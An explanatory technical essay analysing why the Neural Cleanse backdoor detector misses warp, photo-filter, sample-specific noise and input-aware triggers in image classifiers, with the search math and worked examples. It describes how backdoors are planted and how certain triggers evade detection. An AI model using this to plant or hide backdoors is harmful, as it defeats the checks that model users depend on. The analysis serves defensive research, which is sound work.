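# Why mask-and-pattern trigger inversion misses warping, filter and invisible backdoors

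## How Neural Cleanse searches for a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model so that it gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular sign, and behaves normally otherwise. In an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, the sign is a change to the image called the trigger, and the output the attacker chose is called the target label. Researchers usually judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target label.

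Many people run models that somebody else trained, and an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal a backdoor because none of their test images contains the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. For each label, the method computes the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to all images, and it flags a label whose patch is abnormally small. Trigger inversion is the general technique of using a model and some clean images to compute an input change that acts as a trigger for a given label.

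Neural Cleanse works well on backdoors triggered by a small fixed patch, but it often misses those triggered by a slight warp of the image, a photo filter, hidden noise that differs from image to image, or a new pattern generated for each image. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still lists triggers spread across the whole input among those that can escape it. This section describes the algorithm in some detail because the competing explanations for these misses place the fault in different parts of it.

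### The attack and the defender

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the basic method for planting a backdoor. The attacker adds triggered copies of randomly chosen training images, gives those copies the label they want, and trains the network on the enlarged set. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, the triggers were a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Gu et al. ran the single-pixel attack ninety times, once for every way of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits failed to get the attacker's label.

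A second experiment used American traffic signs, and one of the triggers was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The network classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The white square in the bottom right corner comes from Wang and colleagues, who re-created the BadNets attack for their own tests. They also narrowed the definition of a backdoor. In the ninety MNIST attacks, the trigger turned one chosen digit into one other digit. Wang and colleagues require the trigger to send images to the same target label whatever their true label, and their search relies on this requirement.

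Neural Cleanse assumes that the defender has the trained model, enough computing power to run and modify it, and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. According to Wang's slides for the conference talk, the defender does not have the attacker's poisoned samples. Without any triggered images to examine, the defender can only find the trigger through the model.

### The search

The search needs a general form for a trigger, and Wang and colleagues chose a mask and a pattern. The pattern is a full picture's worth of colours. The mask is a grid of values from 0 to 1, one per pixel, that says how far the pattern overwrites the image there. Applied to an image x, the two give

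$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot \text{pattern}$$

at every pixel. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the original colour completely, where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and in between the two colours mix. The red, green and blue channels of a pixel share one mask value, so the mask cannot overwrite the blue in a pixel and spare the red.

The attacks that Wang and colleagues considered used only mask values of 0 and 1. Their search also allows values in between because a continuous mask is differentiable, which lets gradient descent adjust it in small steps. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes how the mask values are kept between 0 and 1. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number w for each pixel, and the mask value is tanh(w)/2 + 0.5.

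Neural Cleanse assumes a trigger that overwrites a small area of the image, but writers often describe its search as adding a perturbation. Wang and colleagues themselves write of triggers "added" to inputs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the method as computing a perturbation for each class, though it also notes the assumption that the trigger overwrites a small area.

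Unlike Neural Cleanse, *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) searches for an additive change. It looks for one perturbation v such that x + v, clipped to the valid range of brightness, changes the label. If two pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 shifts both by the same amount, to 0.3 and 0.9. Blending them half and half with white gives 0.6 and 0.9, and a mask value of 1 turns both white. In the formula above, the shift is m·(pattern − x), so it depends on the pixel's original value, but only because the mask moves each pixel towards a fixed colour. The larger the mask value, the less of the original picture remains.

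For a suspected target label, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\text{cross-entropy}\big(\text{target label},\, f(x')\big) + \lambda\cdot\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over the clean images, where f is the model. The cross-entropy is the usual training loss of a classifier. Here it is low when the model assigns the altered images to the suspected label with confidence. The second term is the mask norm, the sum of all the mask's values (its L1 norm), and it serves as the size of the trigger. An opaque square of 4 × 4 pixels has a mask norm of 16 whatever its colour. A mask with the value 0.1 at each of the 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image has a norm of 102.4, more than six times as much, although every single pixel keeps nine tenths of its original colour.

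Lambda sets the trade-off between the two terms. With a small lambda, the mask can grow until the trigger works on almost every image. Raising lambda shrinks the mask but makes the trigger fail on some images. Wang and colleagues adjust lambda during the optimisation so that the model assigns the suspected label to more than 99% of the clean images once the trigger is added, and they report that detection is not sensitive to the exact threshold.

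Because of this rule, the search ends with a highly successful trigger for every label, including those that no attacker has touched. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on versions of the image-and-text model CLIP and found success rates above 99% on both clean and backdoored models. The success rate therefore cannot distinguish a target label from any other, which leaves only the mask norm to do so.

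Neural Cleanse runs the whole optimisation once per label, treating each label in turn as the suspected target, which takes a long time when a model has many labels. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics card. They found that the ranking of the labels by mask norm settles early, so they also tried stopping the search after about ten iterations and finishing it only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and another 100 drawn at random to estimate the spread. This cut the time to 1.3 hours and left the result almost unchanged.

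### The outlier test

The searches produce one mask norm per label, and the last step is to check whether any of them is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues first find the median of the norms and each norm's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. They multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the norms are normally distributed. A label's anomaly index is its norm's distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. They treat a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

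Suppose the mask norms for a model's ten labels are 12, 88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 103, 106, 110 and 118. Their median is 98.5, and the median distance from it is 7. Multiplying that distance by the constant 1.4826 gives about 10.4. The first label's norm is 86.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 86.5 / 10.4, or about 8.3. The test flags the label because this is well above the threshold of 2.

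If the first label's norm were 90 instead of 12, the median would still be 98.5 and the median distance still 7, but that label's index would drop to about 0.8. The model could be just as thoroughly backdoored as before, but the test compares only mask sizes, and the target label's mask would now be an ordinary size. To be flagged in this example, a label would need a norm below about 78.

The index also depends on the other labels. If the nine clean norms were scattered twice as widely around the same median, the label with a norm of 12 would score about 4.2 instead of 8.3. The median describes clean labels only if most labels are clean, which Wang and colleagues explicitly assume. When they planted separate backdoors for more than eight of the 43 labels in a traffic-sign model, the outlier test failed, although the search still recovered a correct trigger for each infected label.

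### Why a small mask should give the backdoor away

Wang and colleagues justify this search geometrically. They treat every possible image as a point in a space that the model divides into regions, one per label. In a clean model, moving all the images of other classes into the region for label A takes a large change, because they differ from A's images in many ways. A backdoor adds another direction, the trigger, along which a small change moves any image into the target label's region.

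They put this as an inequality. Write δ(t) for the smallest change that sends every image to label t, and |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger. If t is the target label, then

$$\delta(t) \;\le\; |T| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t}\, \delta(i)$$

The smallest change that makes the model classify inputs as the target label is at most the size of the trigger, which is far smaller than the smallest change needed for any other label.

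The left half is close to a tautology. The attacker's trigger already sends every image to the target label, so the smallest change that does so cannot be larger. (Even here there is some slack. The white square in the traffic-sign model succeeded on 97.4% of images, while the search insists on more than 99%, so the true trigger would narrowly fail the search's own requirement. The inequality holds exactly only for a perfectly trained trigger.)

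*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* points out that Neural Cleanse amounts to a search for the smallest adversarial patch. Such patches also fool ordinary image classifiers that nobody has tampered with, so the method needs backdoor triggers to be small and the patches for clean labels to be big. This is an empirical assumption, and according to *Blind Backdoors*, the literature on these defences had left it unstated.

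The inequality rests on three premises:

1. The trigger is a mask and a pattern. If it is some other kind of change, its size is not a mask norm, and it puts no ceiling on the norm that the search will find.
2. One mask and one pattern serve all images. The search optimises a single pair over the whole clean set, so a trigger whose pixels change with each image gives it no fixed pair to find.
3. The trigger is small. For a big trigger the left half still holds, but the ceiling is too high to separate the target label from the rest.

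*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* similarly states that Neural Cleanse can detect only "a single, small-size, and invariant trigger".

Wang and colleagues knew of exceptions. They enlarged the white square trigger until its target label no longer stood out, and they discussed "partial" backdoors, which work only on images from certain classes. For partial backdoors they proposed a separate search for every pair of source and target labels, which succeeded on an MNIST model with one infected pair. This loosens the second premise slightly, since the trigger now has to work on every image of only one class, but the search still assumes one fixed mask and pattern for that whole class.

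### What the 2019 tests found

Wang and colleagues tested six infected models. They used the BadNets recipe to train four of them: a digit classifier (MNIST), a German traffic sign classifier (GTSRB) and two face-recognition models (YouTube Face and PubFig). The trigger in these four was a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face-recognition models from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons as strongly as possible. The triggers in these two models, a square and a watermark of text and a symbol, covered about 7% of the image.

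All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models all stayed below 2. In every infected model the target label had the smallest mask norm, although in two models the test also flagged some clean labels. Repeating the search with half of the test images instead of the training images gave the same verdict on every model.

The recovered masks were smaller than the true ones every time, and for the large triggers very much smaller.

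| Infected model | Labels | Attack success rate | Mask norm of true trigger | Mask norm of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.9% | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.4% | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 97.2% | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig | 65 | 97.0% | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 99.9% | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 97.6% | 3,598 | 574.2 |

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the recovered trigger is smaller than the original. The model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different patch works better. The penalty on the mask norm also removes every pixel that isn't needed to cause the misclassification.

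In the four BadNets models, the recovered patch was in the same corner as the original white square and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan models, it was elsewhere in the image and looked nothing like the original. Wang and colleagues also compared the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for the true trigger with the 1% that mattered most for the recovered one, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap was at least 0.58 in the BadNets models and only 0.10 and 0.12 in the Trojan models. They conclude that the Trojan Attack, by strongly activating a few neurons, makes a model respond to a wider range of triggers than the attacker designed, and that the search finds the smallest of them.

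Neural Cleanse caught the two Trojan backdoors without finding the attacker's trigger, because it needed only some small patch that worked. A model trained to react to a warp or a photo filter might well react to some small patch too, and the search would then catch it even though no mask and pattern can imitate the warp. So the three premises are enough for detection, but a backdoor that breaks one of them may still be caught.

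Every trigger in the 2019 tests was one fixed mask and pattern, even the ones meant to be difficult. Wang and colleagues tried squares filled with randomly coloured pixels on four datasets, and triangles and checkerboards on the traffic signs, and Neural Cleanse detected them all. These patterns are harder for an optimiser to reproduce, but they are still patches in a fixed place. The tests are good evidence that Neural Cleanse detects the kind of trigger it assumes, but they don't show whether it detects warps, filters or image-specific noise.

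There are four explanations of why it misses those, and more than one can be true of the same backdoor:

1. The search cannot describe the trigger, because no single mask and pattern does to every image what a warp, a filter or image-specific noise does.
2. The size of the mask does not single out the target label: the search finds a patch that works for it, but the patch is about as big as those for clean labels.
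3. The attacker's training removes small patches that would otherwise have worked, so that even a perfect search over masks and patterns would come back with a large one.
4. The search and the outlier test are unreliable in themselves, since the optimiser can miss a small patch that exists and the test can misjudge the norms it gets (with only two labels it cannot work at all).

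## First explanation: a mask and a pattern cannot describe these triggers

The simplest explanation for why Neural Cleanse misses some backdoors is that it searches for a mask and a pattern, which cannot describe a warp or a photo filter. Both attackers and defenders have argued this. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced a backdoor triggered by a slight warp of the image. They say it evades Neural Cleanse because warping is a different mechanism from blending in a patch, and that all earlier defences assumed triggers were image patches.

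Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, make the same case from the defender's side. (This is a different Wang from the first author of *Neural Cleanse*.) They define a trigger as any function F that turns a clean image x into an image F(x) that the model assigns to the target label. A static trigger is the special case in which F blends one fixed mask and pattern into every image. They call triggers that transform the image, such as a style change or a warp, feature-space triggers. To find these, they propose FeatureRE, which searches the network's internal activations as well as the pixels.

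They find two faults in Neural Cleanse and most of the methods that followed it. A mask and a pattern cannot represent a feature-space trigger, and the limits on trigger size are rules of thumb drawn from earlier attacks. Their example is DFST, an attack that redraws a picture in another style with an image-generating network, changing almost every pixel. Only the first fault is part of the explanation examined here, because the second would remain even if a mask and pattern could reproduce the trigger perfectly.

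Their summary of Neural Cleanse is slightly too harsh. They describe the mask as binary, which could not even tint an image, but the actual search uses a continuous mask, which can. So we have to check each trigger's formula to see whether the trigger lies outside the search.

### What a blend can do to a pixel

The mask value m and the pattern value p are fixed for each pixel and colour channel, and the blend changes the old value x to (1 − m)x + mp. The new value therefore depends only on the old value at that pixel and channel, so two images that match there before the blend also match there afterwards.

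If two images differ by d at a pixel, blending the same pattern into both with mask value m leaves a difference of (1 − m)·d. Since m lies between 0 and 1, blending never enlarges the difference. It scales the difference in red, green and blue by the same factor, 1 − m.

On a single image, a blend can reproduce any trigger exactly if the mask is 1 everywhere and the pattern is the finished triggered image. But that mask and pattern would turn every other image into the same picture, so the limitation appears only when one mask and pattern must work for several images.

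### Warps

WaNet's trigger is a warping field M, which the attacker draws at random once and then applies to every image. For each pixel of the new image, M gives a displacement that says where in the old image to fetch the colour. The formula for the field is

$$M = \phi\big(\uparrow(\psi(\text{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2))\times s)\big)$$

The innermost part draws a random horizontal and vertical displacement, each between −1 and 1, for every point in a coarse k by k grid of control points laid over the image. The function ψ divides these numbers by their mean absolute value, so that the strength s alone sets the average size of the displacements. If the grid held only the four numbers 0.9, −0.3, 0.6 and −0.6, their mean absolute value would be 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 would give 1.5, −0.5, 1 and −1, and multiplying by a strength of 0.5 would then give 0.75, −0.25, 0.5 and −0.5. The arrow stands for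 bicubic interpolation, which enlarges the coarse grid into a smooth field with one displacement per pixel. Finally, φ clips the field so that no pixel takes its colour from outside the image.

In the main experiments, k is 4 and s is 0.5. If s is read in pixels, the control points move by an average of half a pixel along each axis. Nguyen and Tran found the effect almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75. They also explained how the warp works to 40 participants and asked them which signs were genuine in a mix of 25 warped traffic signs and the 25 originals. The participants took 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine, compared with at most 8.7% for four older kinds of trigger.

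They preferred this elastic warp to a simple shift, rotation or change of perspective because cameras produce those simpler changes all the time. If one of them were the trigger, an ordinary photograph taken from a slightly different angle could look exactly like a triggered one.

A displacement of half a pixel points between pixels, so the warp mixes the neighbours. This is bilinear sampling, in which each of the surrounding pixels counts in proportion to its nearness. Along a single row, with every pixel fetching its colour from a distance d to the right, the rule is

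$$x'_i = (1-d)\,x_i + d\,x_{i+1}$$

This has the same form as a blend with mask value d, except that the neighbouring pixel takes the place of the pattern, and that pixel changes from image to image. Nguyen and Tran make the same distinction in their slides for the WaNet talk, where they describe the older triggers as "unrelated to image content". A pattern's colours are chosen in advance, whereas a warp only rearranges colours already in the image.

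Two rows of four pixels are enough to prove that no mask and pattern can do this. Shift both by half a pixel, and let the last pixel keep its value because there is nothing to its right:

| | Before the warp | After the warp |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Second row | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The second pixel is 0 in both rows. The warp changes it to 0.5 in the first row and leaves it at 0 in the second. A blend would give (1 − m)·0 + m·p = m·p in both rows. Since m·p can't equal both 0.5 and 0, no mask and pattern can reproduce the warp, even with mask values outside the range from 0 to 1. The additive search of Xiang and colleagues also fails here, since it would have to add 0.5 to this pixel in the first row and 0 in the second, but it can add only one value.

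The blend that best matches the warp on average is least accurate at the edges of objects, the only places where the warp changes anything. Suppose each pixel is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and has the same value as its right-hand neighbour nine times out of ten. This is a crude model of photographs, where neighbouring pixels are mostly alike. The blend with the smallest squared error then has a mask value of 0.1 and a mid-grey pattern. It turns 0 into 0.05 and 1 into 0.95 whatever the neighbour is. Where the neighbour differs, the warp turns a 0 into 0.5, so the blend is off by 0.45. The best blend therefore adds a faint grey tint to the whole image and reproduces none of the warp.

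Thirty-two random numbers determine WaNet's whole warping field. A mask and pattern for a 32 × 32 colour image has 1,024 mask values and 3,072 colour values, more than a hundred times as many numbers, but still cannot express a shift by half a pixel, so the obstacle is not the trigger's complexity. The attack also does not depend on a particular draw of those 32 numbers. Nguyen and Tran trained eight models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each with a different random field, and the attack success rate averaged 99.4%.

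For warps, then, the claim about the search space is simply true. A filter trigger needs more care.

### Photo filters

A filter trigger recolours the whole image, as Instagram's filters do. In *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested models with five such filters. Gotham turns the image black and white. Nashville gives it a pastel, slightly pink palette, and Kelvin strongly saturates the colours and adds a sepia effect. The paper describes Lomo only as a "film camera from Russia" and Toaster as the "Date Night" filter.

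The simplest kind of filter is a rule g that takes a pixel's red, green and blue values and returns three new ones. The rule is the same for every pixel and every image, and neighbouring pixels don't affect the result, so the proof with the two rows doesn't apply. Whether a blend can reproduce a filter depends on g.

Zhang and colleagues use a formula that would put every filter inside Neural Cleanse's search, although they don't make this point. An earlier version of their work, Zhang, Chen and Koushanfar (2021), in *TAD*, has the same formula under slightly different symbols. Inside the affected area, the new value of a pixel is

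$$x' = C + \theta\,x$$

where C is a colour and θ says how much of the original remains. For a polygon pasted onto the image, θ is 0. For a filter, it lies between 0 and 1 and the affected area is the whole image. Now set the mask value to 1 − θ and the pattern to C / (1 − θ), and this is a blend. The pattern is always a valid colour so long as the filter never pushes a pixel out of range: an original value of 1 becomes C + θ, which can be at most 1, so C is at most 1 − θ. With θ = 0.8 and C = 0.1, for example, the mask value is 0.2 and the pattern is mid-grey.

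This formula is too simple for some of the filters on Zhang and colleagues' own list, so it doesn't show that the first explanation is false for all filters. The following table sorts common colour changes by whether a blend can reproduce them. "Mean" is the average of a pixel's red, green and blue values.

| Colour change | New value | Mask and pattern that reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pink tint | 0.8x + 0.2·pink | 0.2 everywhere, pink |
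| Darkening | 0.7x | 0.3 everywhere, black |
| Lower contrast | 0.5x + 0.25 | 0.5 everywhere, mid-grey |
| Darker corners | (1 − m)x, with m rising towards the corners | the same m, black |
| Higher contrast | 1.5x − 0.25, cut off at 0 and 1 | none |
| Dimming only the blue | 0.7x for blue, x for red and green | none |
| Black and white | mean | none |
| Stronger colours | mean + 1.5(x − mean) | none |

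A blend cannot raise contrast because it cannot enlarge differences between values. The change in the table moves 0.4 down to 0.35 and 0.6 up to 0.65, so a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.3. A blend could only do this with a mask value of −0.5, which the search does not allow. Photo editors often use a curve instead of a straight line, such as taking the square root of each value to brighten the shadows. The square root leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, but the only blend that does so has a mask value of 0, which leaves every value in between unchanged too.

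Neural Cleanse cannot express the filter that dims blue because it uses the same mask for every color channel. The filter needs a mask value of 0.3 with a black pattern for blue, and a mask value of 0 for red and green. A version with a separate mask for each channel could express it, so the obstacle is a design choice and has little to do with patches.

The two-row proof also works for a black-and-white filter, with colour channels in place of neighbouring pixels. A grey pixel with the values (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and a dark red one with (0.6, 0, 0) have the same red value. Averaging the channels keeps the grey pixel's red value at 0.6 but lowers the dark red pixel's to 0.2, whereas a blend has to give both the same new value. The closest a blend can get is to mix in grey, which weakens the colours but also weakens the contrast between light and dark by the same factor. Removing all the colour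 this way removes the picture too. A filter that strengthens colours combines both problems, because each new value depends on the other channels and the differences between channels grow.

Gotham is therefore outside the search space, and so is Kelvin because of its saturation. Nashville seems to be inside it. Its pastel, pinkish look is roughly lower contrast plus a pink tint, and a mask and pattern can produce both together. If the filter does little more than that, the search can describe it well, though only with a mask that covers the whole image. The descriptions of Lomo and Toaster have too little detail to tell whether either filter is inside the search space.

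The term "feature-space trigger" covers warps, black-and-white filters and plain tints. Wang, Mei and colleagues' argument that a mask and a pattern cannot describe the trigger holds equally for warps and black-and-white filters, but not for plain tints. When Neural Cleanse misses a backdoor triggered by a tint, there must be another reason.

### Hidden noise that depends on the image

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces ISSBA, an attack that makes triggers using a method for hiding messages in images. An encoder network takes an image and a short text string and returns a nearly identical image with the string hidden in it. The string is the same for every image and can be the target label's name or number, or even a random character. A decoder network learns to read the hidden string. The two networks train together, with one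 part of the training loss rewarding a readable string and three others penalising visible change.

The attacker runs a tenth of the training images through the encoder and gives them the target label. The attack success rate was above 99% both on a 200-class part of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and on a set of faces of 100 people. In the notation used so far,

$$x' = x + r(x, \text{string})$$

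where r is the noise that the encoder adds. *GhostEncoder* (2023), which carries the idea over to networks trained without labels, calls r a residual image and treats it as the trigger. The string never changes, but r does, because the encoder fits the noise to the picture.

A sample-specific trigger changes pixels in a way that depends on the image that receives it. Li and colleagues define a sample-specific attack as one in which any two different images must carry different triggers. They contrast this with an older attack that mixes a fixed picture t into every image x at a constant strength λ, giving (1 − λ)x + λt, which is a blend with the mask value λ. They argue that a synthesised trigger, such as the one Neural Cleanse computes, is valid only if the attacker's trigger is the same for all images.

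This noise is larger than the word "invisible" suggests. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 11 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The largest change to a single value was about 83 steps. Still, they judge that the images look natural, and the 20 × 20 white square they used for comparison had a slightly worse signal-to-noise ratio and a far larger maximum change.

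No blend reproduces the encoder exactly. If two images have the same value at some pixel and the encoder adds different noise there, the argument from the two rows applies again. How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly the backdoor relies on the noise matching the image, which Li and colleagues tested. They added the noise made for one test image to another, randomly chosen one, and ran the backdoored model on the result. The attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on the faces.

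The second number is a problem for the argument. If borrowed noise works on 98.1% of faces on average, at least one piece of noise must work on about that share of them, and the attacker could have used it as a fixed trigger for every face. The face attack meets the strict definition of a sample-specific attack because the encoder produces different noise each time, but which noise is used makes little difference to whether the attack works. Li and colleagues suspect this is because faces resemble each other, and they leave the question to future work.

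Fixed noise is additive, so it is not quite a blend, but a blend can roughly imitate it. A white pattern with a mask value of 0.1 raises a pixel value of 0.2 to 0.28 and one of 0.8 to 0.82, both in the right direction. We can't tell from the formulas whether the face model would respond to so rough a copy. The claim that no single trigger works for all images is well supported for the ImageNet model and close to refuted for the face model, although the same method produced both models.

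### A new mask and pattern for every image

The input-aware dynamic attack comes from the authors of WaNet, a year earlier. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, kept the blend and gave up the idea that it should be the same each time:

$$x' = x\cdot(1-m(x)) + p(x)\cdot m(x)$$

Here m(x) and p(x) are the outputs of two small generator networks that take the clean image as input. The mask generator returns one value per pixel, shared by the three colour channels, as in Neural Cleanse. The attacker trains the mask generator first, freezes it, and then trains the pattern generator together with the backdoored classifier.

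For any one image, this trigger is therefore the kind that Neural Cleanse searches for. It is often small, too. Wu, Chen and colleagues re-created the attack with a mask density of 0.032, according to the supplementary material of *BackdoorBench*, their benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. On a 32 × 32 pixel image, that comes to about 33 fully covered pixels, about twice the area of the 4 × 4 square that Neural Cleanse found easily in 2019.

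The search struggles with these triggers because it optimises one mask and one pattern over all the clean images at once. Suppose the generators put a red stroke in the top left corner of one image and a green stroke in the bottom right corner of another. A single mask could still carry both strokes, and the trigger might still work despite the extra stroke in each image. But if the first image needs red and the second needs green at the same pixel, one pattern cannot supply both colours. With thousands of images, such conflicts are bound to be widespread.

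Nguyen and Tran wrote two conditions into their definition. The first, diversity, says that the triggers for two images must differ by more than some fixed fraction of the difference between the images:

$$\frac{\lVert g(x_j)-g(x_i)\rVert}{\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert} > \epsilon$$

where g(x) is the trigger generated for x. The second, non-reusability, says that an image carrying another image's trigger must keep its correct label. Diversity alone would not be enough, as the faces in the ISSBA experiment show: the triggers there all differ, and nearly all of them are interchangeable. Non-reusability is a condition on the model, and the attacker has to train for it, which Nguyen and Tran did.

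Each trigger largely worked only on the image it was made for. When one test image's trigger was put on another, the CIFAR-10 model still gave the correct label for 88.2% of the images, and the traffic-sign model for 96.8%. When images carried their own triggers, both models assigned the target label more than 99% of the time. The CIFAR-10 model therefore misclassified about 12% of images with a borrowed trigger, including some it would have got wrong anyway. No trigger that the generators produce comes near the 99% success rate across images that Neural Cleanse requires of a candidate.

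The four triggers fall outside the search in different ways. A mask and pattern cannot describe a warp, because each new pixel depends on neighbouring pixels, or some filters, because they mix colour channels or amplify differences in pixel values. ISSBA's noise and the input-aware patches vary from image to image, but a fixed trigger can replace the noise on face images, and any single input-aware patch is an ordinary mask and pattern.

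### From an undescribable trigger to a missed backdoor

Neural Cleanse cannot describe these triggers, but the formulas alone don't prove that this is why it misses the backdoors.

A warp has no mask norm, so the attacker's trigger no longer sets an upper bound on the norm of the smallest mask for the target label. The only remaining bound is trivial. An opaque mask over the whole image, showing a picture of the target class, will always make the model predict that label, and on a 32 × 32 image its norm is 1,024. The smallest working mask for the target label can have any norm up to that, so it may be large, like those of the clean labels, or it may happen to be small.

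Nguyen and Tran argue that the input-aware attack evades trigger inversion because its trigger varies from image to image, "so there is no such small pattern that can ...". This conclusion is too strong. The variation implies only that none of the generated triggers has to work on all inputs. Whether some other small pattern does depends on the trained model and can't be determined from the trigger's definition alone.

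There is good reason to expect such patterns, because a classifier is trained on labelled images, not on the attacker's formula, and can use any regularity that separates the triggered images from the rest. In the first of the two rows above, the warp put a value of 0.5 where there was a sharp step from 0 to 1. A model could learn to respond to such half-tones in certain places without learning anything about displacement, and a few well-placed grey pixels might then activate the backdoor. In the 2019 Trojan models, the search had already succeeded with a patch the attacker never designed.

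Filter backdoors give some direct evidence that a trigger outside the search space does not always evade the search. Zhang and colleagues report that a pasted polygon can also trigger some models backdoored with a filter, while no filter triggers the models backdoored with a polygon. They therefore check each model for polygons first and filters second. They don't say how many filter models responded to polygons. They also found clean models that react to their test triggers much as backdoored ones do, so some of the polygons may have been ordinary adversarial patches unrelated to the backdoor.

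Nguyen and Tran had to add a special training step, the noise mode, before their WaNet models could pass Neural Cleanse. This suggests that the limits of a mask and a pattern aren't the whole explanation, because they cannot describe the warp with or without that step.

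## Second explanation: the size of the mask does not single out the target label

Neural Cleanse can describe a plain tint exactly but can still miss a backdoor triggered by one, because its outlier test identifies the target label by mask size. According to the second explanation, this test fails because the target label's mask works but is no smaller than the others, either because the attacker's trigger is large or because small patches work for clean labels too.

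### Larger squares

The best evidence for this explanation comes from ordinary square triggers. Wang and colleagues backdoored traffic-sign models with white squares ranging from 4 × 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 × 16 (25%), then ran Neural Cleanse with its usual settings. The recovered masks grew with the squares. Once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, the norm of the target label's mask became hard to distinguish from those of the clean labels, and the anomaly index fell below the threshold of 2.

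A white square that is the same in every image is the kind of trigger the search assumes. These models differed only in the size of the square, so a mask and a pattern can represent the trigger in all of them, and detection must have failed for another reason.

The limit was different on other data. Neural Cleanse detected squares covering up to 18% of the image on MNIST (about 140 of 784 pixels) and up to 39% on YouTube Face (about 1,000 of 2,585). On the traffic signs, the 14 × 14 square covers 19% (196 of 1,024).

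Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the patches that the clean labels need. The outlier test compares each label only with the rest. In the earlier example of ten mask norms, suppose the infected label has a norm of 50 instead of 12. The nine clean norms run from 88 to 118, so the infected label scores about 4.7 and the test flags it. Now suppose the trigger and the backdoor stay the same, but the images are easier to push from one class to another, and every clean label needs a patch only half as large. The clean norms then run from 44 to 59, the median is 50, and the infected label scores zero.

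Wang and colleagues add that a model with more labels needs larger patches for its clean labels, so larger triggers can still be detected. YouTube Face, with 1,283 labels, fits this. The other two datasets give it little support, since their detection limits are almost equal even though the traffic signs have 43 labels and the digits only ten. Wang and colleagues also describe the size of the clean labels' patches as a measure of how distinct the classes look, which is probably a better guide than the number of labels. The two are hard to separate because the three datasets also differ in image size, subject and network.

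Large white squares are not much of a threat in practice, since anybody who looks at the image will see them. Wang and colleagues make this point too, but add that an attacker might find a way to enlarge a trigger while keeping it inconspicuous. Tinting the whole image is one way to do this.

### What the mask norm measures

The mask norm is the number of pixels the mask covers multiplied by its average opacity over them. Unlike the trigger's visibility, it does not depend on the pattern's colours or the image underneath. The blend changes a pixel by m·(pattern − x), which is close to zero wherever the pattern resembles the image.

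Two examples on a 32 × 32 image show how much the two measures can differ. Both are calculated from the blend formula, not measured in experiments.

The first trigger is a uniform tint with an opacity of 30%. Its mask has the value 0.3 at each of the 1,024 pixels, so its norm is about 307. This is larger than the 196 of a 14 × 14 square, the largest that Neural Cleanse detected on the traffic signs, and the 256 of the 16 × 16 square that it missed. If the tint is mid-grey, a pixel of brightness 0.4 changes only to 0.43, a difference of about 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

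The second trigger is fixed noise that raises or lowers every colour value by 8 steps, or about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. On a mid-grey image, a pattern value of 1 can produce each increase and a value of 0 each decrease. Both are 0.5 away from mid-grey, so the mask value must be 0.031 / 0.5, or about 0.063. The red, green and blue channels share this mask value, but the noise can still raise one and lower another because the pattern has a separate value for each channel. The mask's norm is 0.063 × 1,024, or about 64, the same as for an opaque square of 8 × 8 pixels.

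On real photographs, the blend only approximates this noise. With the same mask value, a white pattern raises a pixel of brightness 0.8 by about 3 steps, while a black one lowers it by about 13. The mask's norm stays at 64 because it does not depend on the image.

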